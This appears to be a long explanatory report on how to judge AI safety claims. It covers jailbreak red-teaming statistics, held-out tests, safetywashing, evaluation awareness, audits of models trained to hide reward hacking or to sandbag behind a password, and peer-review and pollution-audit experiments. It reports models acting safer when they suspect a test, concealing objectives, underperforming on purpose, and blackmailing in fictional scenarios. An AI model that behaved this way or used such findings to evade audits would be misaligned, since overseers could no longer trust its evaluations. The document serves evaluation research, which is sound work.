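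The bound also assumes that the team reports everything it did. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A company that ran ten batches would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it could publish only that one. Setting a stopping rule in advance reduces the opportunity for such selective reporting. AISI has released a tool that keeps running automated tests where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

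None of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5. By the same arithmetic, the upper bound on the share of such attacks that are universal jailbreaks is about 0.3%. But the attack techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 attacks were representative of all these combinations, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks and the test could still plausibly have found none.

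FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools could expect to spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but probably more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists at all. A well-funded group could afford $14,000. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

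All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but real attackers learn from earlier attempts. Suppose each new idea has a 1% chance of getting through. If attempts were independent, about 10 in 1,000 would succeed. But an attacker who finds a reusable method, which takes about 100 attempts on average, will repeat it, and the remaining 900 attempts will succeed too. The attacker can also share the method, so other people succeed on their first attempt.

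The competition may have shown this effect. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late, after participants had practised for weeks, and they warn that this may have inflated its measured failure rate. One team's attempts can also be too similar to count as independent. A team learns much less from 300 rewordings of one idea than from 300 different ideas, though it would report 300 attempts either way.

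Attacks can be much more effective when they adapt to the model's replies. On *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of automated safety tests, Grok 4.1 scored between 97 and 99 out of 100 against two sets of fixed attacks but only 38 against an adaptive one. GPT-5 had similar scores against the fixed attacks and fell to 75 against the adaptive one. Claude 4.5 fell only to 96, so good results against fixed attacks sometimes hold up. However, the fixed attacks alone could not have distinguished these three models.

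FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run at this scale, although Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026 AISI had already announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against such models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later and may resist it, but FAR.AI's test can't show whether they do. For well-defended models, the hours or dollars an adaptive expert needs to find a jailbreak are more informative than the success rate of fixed attacks, even though such figures usually depend on a handful of people.

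### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies and governments were relying on red teaming for more than it could deliver, and that using it as an answer to every concern about a model's safety "verges on security theater". A US executive order had mentioned the practice eight times, but its loose definition left open which risks to look for, who should look for them and what should happen afterwards.

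The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, on systems such as GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, support the charge to some extent. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Organisers published specific examples in only half the cases. Some had asked testers to look for anything "harmful", and testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to produce. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. A company can therefore gain credibility by announcing that it has red-teamed a model without saying what it found, which the researchers call "approval-stamping".

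In a survey of 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harm people can reasonably dispute, such as borderline hate speech. Only 19 focused on clear-cut failures such as leaking private information. People who disagree about what counts as a failure will also disagree about whether a safeguard has passed.

The six cases are old, and Feffer and colleagues found them through news stories and public reports, so they may not represent what companies do in private. In its test, FAR.AI also avoided several of the faults by naming the domains, defining a failure and reporting how often its graders were wrong. The complaint about consequences is harder to answer, because neither FAR.AI nor AISI can stop a company from releasing a model that fails.

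Majumdar and colleagues object that red teams focus on the model rather than the organisation using it. Even if a model resists every prompt, staff may give it access to systems it doesn't need, stop reading alerts because most are false alarms, or have no safe way to reverse a bad update. Performance can also deteriorate after release as conditions change. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is performative without a process for fixing the problems it finds and checking the fixes.

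The break-in at Hugging Face supports their argument. No malicious user had tricked OpenAI's agents into it, so a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not have prevented it.

Some red teams do look beyond the model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff describe their work as emulating real attacks on complete systems. This tests the surrounding software too, but it doesn't by itself examine how managers decide on a release or whether anyone responds to an alert. Majumdar and colleagues have so far only proposed red-teaming a system throughout its life. They acknowledge that this would require organisational changes and tools that developers have yet to build, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

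Neither criticism affects red teaming's main strength, which is proving claims wrong. No number of trials without a failure can establish that a safeguard stops every user, because the claim covers an unlimited number of cases, but one reproducible failure refutes it. To refute it, the red team doesn't need a representative sample, an estimate of the failure rate or an agreed definition of red teaming. FAR.AI's results, for example, rule out any claim that Grok 4.5's safeguards reliably stopped attacks built from publicly known techniques. Feffer and colleagues themselves note that in all six of their cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

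Reproducibility matters because graders make mistakes. In its first round, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on 40 requests, or 60,000 combinations for each model. If every attempt failed but the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of them, they would report almost 1,400 successes. A single flagged answer is therefore a reason to test an attack further, not proof that it works. To catch such errors, FAR.AI retested promising attacks on 24 new requests in the same domain, then ran those that still worked on all 72. A sceptic would also want a person to read the answers and another team to repeat the attack on the same version of the model.

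The details needed to repeat an attack could also help criminals, so FAR.AI left them out of its public report. It sent the full version to frontier companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes and established security researchers. A developer that disputes a finding can therefore run the attack on its own model.

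## Checking whether a claimed improvement is real

Developers usually fix a weakness they learn of and then report that the new version is safer. For example, OpenAI found that Astra never went after forbidden targets in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol often had. Such a change is unlikely to be due to chance, but the same results could come from training on similar tests, or from a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Similar doubts apply when a company says its revised framework is stronger.

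### From 20 failures to 8

Suppose a red team makes 200 attempts against a model and 20 succeed. The developer changes the safeguards, and in a second round 8 of 200 attempts succeed. The success rate of the attacks has fallen from 10% to 4%.

Rates like these vary by chance from one round to the next. The standard error of the difference, which measures the typical size of that variation, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 200) ≈ 0.025

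A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 1 to 11 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the results are fairly good evidence of a real fall. But the fall could be as small as 1 point, which a reader would not guess from "failures down 60%".

The calculation assumes 200 separate attempts. If the team tried 50 prompts four times each, and every prompt either always worked or never did, each round has only 50 observations and the interval runs from about −4 to 16. Testing both versions on the same 200 prompts narrows the interval instead. It runs from about 2 to 10 if the new version blocked 16 of the 20 prompts that used to work but let through 4 that the old version had blocked.

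All these intervals allow only for chance. The table adds three invented follow-up tests, each of which deals with a different problem.

| Test | Old version: failures in 200 | New version: failures in 200 | Fall in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 20 | 8 | 6 (1 to 11) |
| New prompts of the same kind | 19 | 16 | 1.5 (−4 to 7) |
| Original answers, with one judge for both versions | 20 | 12 | 4 (−1 to 9) |
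| New testers who adapt to each version | 36 | 30 | 3 (−4 to 10) |

The new prompts matter if the developer used the original test to tune the fix. The fix may do little more than make the model refuse the 20 prompts that worked and close variants of them.

In the row on judges, the developer had switched to an automated judge that missed a third of the failures. The new judge counted 8 failures in answers where the original judge finds 12. This error is realistic, given that FAR.AI's graders missed almost a quarter of successful attacks.

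The adaptive testers study how the fix works and look for ways around it. The same people need to attack both versions for the same amount of time. Comparing the adaptive testers' 30 successes against the new version with the first team's 20 against the old one would make the fix look harmful when the testers had simply improved.

In all three follow-ups, the interval includes both zero and an improvement of 7 points or more, so nobody has shown whether the fix worked.

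### Tuning to a known test

Developers can tune to a test without meaning to cheat. Engineers read the failures, change something, run the test again and keep whichever version scores best. If they tried ten versions of a fix that made no difference, and each failed about 20 times in 200 on average, the best of the ten would fail only about 14 times by chance.

A held-out test checks whether an improvement is real by using prompts that the developer doesn't see until the fix is final. Preferably, someone outside the company should keep the prompts and replace them after use, because the developer can learn something about them from each result. Test material can also get into a model's training data by accident. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored had adequately disclosed how much their training data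 overlapped with their tests.

Evaluators can check a claim about ordinary use with held-out prompts of the same kind as the old ones. To check a claim about resistance to attack, they also need to try new methods, because attackers will change theirs once the old ones stop working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

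### Changing the measure

To keep the measure from shifting, a developer can choose the definition of a failure, the judge and the scoring formula before making the change. If a better judge becomes available later, the developer should also use it to regrade the old version's answers, which requires having kept them.

Whether a higher score reflects a real improvement depends partly on the scoring formula. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which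 could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. A developer could therefore raise a low score just by making its model label more records unsafe. Averaging the model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones avoids this problem, because a model that always answers "unsafe" then scores 0.5.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how hard it can be to separate changes in developers' conduct from changes in the scoring criteria. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the size of a model. The average score was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. The first finding on Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), is "Companies score worse this year."

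The first two editions used the same 100 indicators, so different criteria can't explain the rise. But the researchers changed their method. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Those reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The public did learn more, but largely because the researchers had asked the companies for information.

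The indicators, the companies assessed and the authorship of some reports all changed in 2025. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, derived 36 from old ones and kept only 9 unchanged. They also added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba and dropped others. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but left that to the researchers in 2025.

Comparing the same companies in both years removes one of these differences. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in 2025. For the eight whose scores can be calculated exactly from the 2025 report, the average fell from 53 to 47, about a third of the headline drop.

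Even this smaller fall mixes conduct with criteria. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for a description as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same vague sentence in both years would lose the point without becoming any more secretive. Other changes are clearly changes in conduct:

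- AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.
- OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider.
- Mistral's flagship model went from open weights to closed.

Small changes in a company's total score mean little. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company, before they settled the differences. Amazon's 2-point fall is well within that range. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, and these responses raised the totals by almost 10 points on average, so a company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into responding.

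The same precautions apply to the claim that a revised framework is stronger. One group of scorers should grade both versions against the same criteria, preferably without knowing which is newer. The Future of Life Institute's grades for successive editions do not meet this standard because its indicators and panel changed. Scorers should also list every commitment the company removed, since total scores can hide these removals.

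### Reporting only the good results

Besides publishing only its cleanest batch of attempts, a company can report only the outcome that looks best. If it measures 20 kinds of harm and reduces none of them, it still has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant fall, if the results are independent. It can also choose after seeing the results which users to include or which of several judges' ratings to use.

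Pre-registration makes it harder for a developer to report only favourable results. Before testing, the developer deposits a dated plan with someone else. The plan names the versions, the prompts, the number of trials, the judge and the main result, which the developer must later report whatever it is. The developer can also report unexpected findings if it labels them as unexpected. The plan gives little protection if the developer has already run the test privately.

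Wang and colleagues show that an early result can mislead. They ran several safety tests on the same models and at first had complete results for only seven. Among those seven, models that were better at recognising safe records on the R-Judge test tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on the AgentHarm test, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

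The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but nobody outside the team dated their notes, and they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore describe all their analyses as exploratory. Developers could describe most of their own before-and-after comparisons the same way.

### General capability mistaken for safety

A new model may do better on a safety test simply because it is better at tests in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety, and they measure how many safety tests allow this.

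They first collected the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that captured the most variation between models. Among chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

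| Safety test | A higher score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
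| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability. A developer could improve its results on those tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

The choice of formula can make a model look better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure of calibration, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a simple version of the formula gives it a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.05. The overconfident model gets the better score because the Brier score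 also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20%.

Their results are dated, because the models are from 2024 or earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary, they cautioned that the correlations may change as models improve, as had already happened with TruthfulQA. They also left out tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, so their criticism doesn't apply to the threshold tests in company frameworks. One reader objected that a correlation shows only how closely two scores move together. If every model scores between 80 and 81, the differences are too small for anyone to claim a breakthrough, even if the correlation is high.

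Later work suggests that capability helps with some kinds of safety and not others. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability by scores on two knowledge tests. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). They were also somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, although this pattern weakened when the researchers added more models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, likewise concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability by more than capability gains would predict.

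The cleanest control is to test the same model with and without the safety change. If the new version is a different model, the next best comparison is with models of similar capability that lack the change. In the example of 20 failures and 8, if equally capable models without the new safeguards fail 5% of the time, the safeguards account for only about 1 point of the 6-point drop.

The new model would still be safer on that test, and its users might not care why. But the reason matters to anyone deciding whether the company's safety work is effective, or whether the gain will last. Greater capability can also bring new dangers that the test doesn't cover. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes this point by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-2, which was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

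### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Because the researchers asked directly, the results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted.

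Researchers agree less about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made it act more safely, because the episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but it then carried out the task.

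If suspecting a test makes a model act more safely, a new version can appear safer only because it suspects tests more often. Suppose the old version suspects a test in 10% of episodes and the new version in 60%, and both act unsafely in 24% of the episodes where they are suspicious and 39% of the rest. The measured rate of unsafe behavior would fall from 37.5% to 30%, although the new version would be no safer in real use.

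*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's stated belief that it was in a test had little effect on its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour, so part of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models recognising the test. The two studies used different models and behaviours, which may explain the disagreement. In another experiment, models trained on documents about how safety tests work got safer scores without ever mentioning a test, so a developer can't rule out the problem by searching a model's reasoning for such mentions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the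 model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

To check for this, testers can put the same request in settings that look like a test and settings that look like ordinary work, then compare the old and new versions in each. An improvement that appears only in the test-like settings is suspect. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) used this approach for fairness, keeping the people and the moral question the same while varying how much the prompt resembled a fairness test. It found that the obvious tests overstated how safely models behaved when the cues were weaker. The method is limited because a model might recognise the realistic settings as tests too. Li and colleagues released their tools so that testers can measure how recognisable a particular test is before relying on it.

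### Rerunning, repeating and using another method

Outsiders can check a claimed improvement by rerunning the developer's test, repeating it with new data or testing the same claim by another method. People call all three replication, but each confirms something different and requires the developer to publish different things.

| What outsiders do | What a matching result confirms | What could still be wrong | What the developer must provide |
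|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | The reported figures are correct for that test | The developer may have tuned to the prompts, or the judge may be poor | Prompts, answers, judge, code, settings and exact model versions |
| Repeat it with new data | The gain extends to new cases of the same kind | The judge may be biased, or the model may recognise this kind of test | How it chose prompts, its definition of a failure, the number of trials, and access to both model versions |
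| Use another method | The model is safer in the stated respect, beyond one kind of test | Both methods may share a flaw, or miss the same harm | A precise claim (which harm, which users, which conditions) and access to both versions |

Even rerunning a test with the same models can be difficult, because companies can change the models behind their online services and researchers can't always request the exact version used before. Wang and colleagues published their stored results and scripts, so anyone can at least repeat the calculations without using the models.

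*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) repeats earlier work with new data. It reports an independent replication of evaluation awareness in 37 open models, so the finding doesn't depend on the particular models or software used in the original studies.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, with a separate set of forbidden questions disguised by jailbreaks. After they controlled for capability, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. This supports the claim that both tests measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe in general, since neither test covers accidents or sabotage. Both tests used OpenAI models as judges, but the correlation fell only to +0.67 when the researchers used a Google model to judge AgentHarm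 instead.

If a rerun reproduces the developer's figures but the gain disappears with new prompts, tuning to the original prompts is a likely cause. If the gain persists with new prompts but doesn't appear with another method, the improvement is probably real but narrow.

Rerunning the evaluation of a revised framework means recalculating the published scores from the scorers' notes. Asking new scorers to grade both versions tests whether the result depends on who did the grading. Searching both versions for loopholes could show that the one with the higher score is easier to evade. The company needs to keep every version public, with its date and a full list of changes.

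Most developers publish too little for outsiders even to rerun their tests. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, only IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce its risk tests. None released them for tests of its safeguards, so no outsider could rerun a before-and-after comparison of the safeguards on any of those companies' flagship models. Publishing every prompt would spoil the test for future use, because the developer might train its next model on them. A developer can avoid this by publishing the prompts it has already used and having an outside evaluator write the next set and keep it private.

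## Experiments on reviewers and auditors

In March 2026, METR overlooked the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Ordinary reviews can't show how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows which errors went unnoticed. Researchers can find out by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. They can also give the same work to two panels, or change the terms on which auditors work and see whether the reports change.

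### Planted errors in scientific papers

Human peer reviewers do badly on this kind of test. The BMJ, a medical journal, added nine major errors to each of three papers on randomised trials. It sent them to 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors on average, depending on the paper. On one paper the standard deviation was 1.9 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally good, chance would have produced at most about 1.4, so some were probably much more skilled or careful than others.

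Training doesn't seem to help peer reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials' results were inconsistent, though, and a modest benefit remains possible.

The best AI reviewers now find most planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then tested how many of them twelve AI systems could find. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 61% and 81%. Two small models trained to review papers found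 less than 3%.

Instructions made a large difference for some systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors when the prompt only asked for a referee report, and 37% when it specified what to check. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed. Skepthical found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%, probably because it was the only one that had to open the cited papers. That lead disappeared in machine learning, where the other models' training seemed to have covered the literature already. Reviewing a safety case is more like the astrophysics test, because reviewers won't already know what is in a developer's internal test records.

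Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on clean copies to count false alarms. Published papers have errors of their own, so a complaint about a clean copy may be correct, and other models and mechanical checks judged each one. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical complaints, which may have favoured Skepthical.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every exclusion, and no system asked about it. This is worrying for reviews of risk reports, because the developer decides what to include in them.

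The same test shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while catching its 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Because the test did not penalize false alarms, a system that objected to every sentence would have scored higher.

Pooling reviewers helps only if they miss different problems. Litvak gained a lot by combining different systems but nothing by running the same model three times. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Pooling also increases false alarms. If five reviewers each independently flag 10% of sound passages by mistake, together they will flag 41%.

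### Models with something to hide

Researchers can plant faults in AI models too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

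That is encouraging, but three out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The exercise also included no models without a problem, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported one that wasn't there.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that were not sandbagging. Staff from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to mislead the auditors. The blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

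The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two models correctly.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without being able to detect it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable detection rate. The red team had also trained the models specifically to fool the auditors, which is a fair test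 of whether auditors can catch a malicious developer but perhaps too hard a test of whether they can find accidental faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran many more trials by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

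| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More access sometimes made the audit worse. With the honesty tool, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Access to a model's internals is therefore not enough, and auditors also need to show that they can use it.

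The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the scoring was generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Two committees, the same papers

A judgment such as "this evidence is adequate" has no agreed right answer, so researchers cannot test it by planting a fault. They can instead measure whether a second panel would reach the same judgment.

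NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. In 2014 it did this with about 10% of submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about accepting 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and this time the reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of these papers, or 23%.

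The disagreement rate of 23% understates how inconsistent the committees were, because both rejected most submissions. Even two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on only 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35%, of papers. Disagreement was much higher among accepted papers, with each committee rejecting about half of those that the other accepted. The committees agreed more often about weak papers, and each accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

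Part of this disagreement is noise around a cut-off. If borderline cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16%. When the chairs who had handled the disputed papers saw the other committee's reviews, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes, though, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

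The result most relevant to safety reviews is about ethics flags, which reviewers could use to refer a paper for separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about half a paper, so the flags were informative, but only weakly. Without cases where the right answer was known, the experiment couldn't show whether both sets of committees missed most of the troubling papers or flagged harmless ones.

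Agreement wouldn't prove that the panels were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. They also estimate that personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for how harsh each reviewer was. That may be acceptable at a conference, where variety in taste can stop every committee from rejecting the same kind of paper, but it is less acceptable when a developer asks one panel whether a model is safe to release, especially since the panel's judgment matters most in close cases.

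The comparison with safety panels isn't exact, because NeurIPS reviewers judged novelty and importance as well as correctness, and papers were competing for limited places. Safety panels with a clear standard might agree more often, but testing this would require having two panels review the same material.

AI has since made peer reviewers' work harder. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites early measurements that link signs of generative AI in researchers' writing with 36% to 60% more preprints. Feige writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that AI is more often producing, almost entirely on its own, work comparable to papers at major theory conferences. NeurIPS (2026) now requires an audit trail for position papers that show significant AI involvement. STOC, a leading theory conference, limits each author to five submissions for 2027 and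 requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The reviewers in these experiments had no obvious reason to keep quiet about what they found. An auditor who wants the client's business next year does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

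- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, the audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements would normally cost, so some auditors probably never took them.

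Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

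Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator usually imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, on factories that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely on those that exceeded it slightly. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

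The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The changes also supported one another. Auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers if nobody had repeated their measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought in clients if auditors hadn't been assigned at random.

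AI developers also often choose their own evaluators, so those evaluators face the same conflict of interest. Checking a sample of their results is useful here too. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, the chance that someone will check at least one of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Other features of the trial are harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, which made random assignment easy. There are only a few frontier developers, and few evaluators have the skills and security arrangements to examine their models. A factory visit took about a day, whereas METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

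A pollution reading can also be compared with a legal limit, and another engineer can repeat it with the same equipment. Repeating an audit of an AI model would require the developer to keep the exact version, its surrounding software and the relevant logs, and two honest auditors might still disagree about what the results meant. The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to get the right answer but had reasons not to report it. The blue team that wrongly flagged three models already had every reason to be accurate, so no payment rule would have prevented its mistake.

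### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that an auditor caught 60% of the faulty systems in a trial and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. The auditor now examines a real system and reports no faults. A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of a serious fault should calculate:

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31
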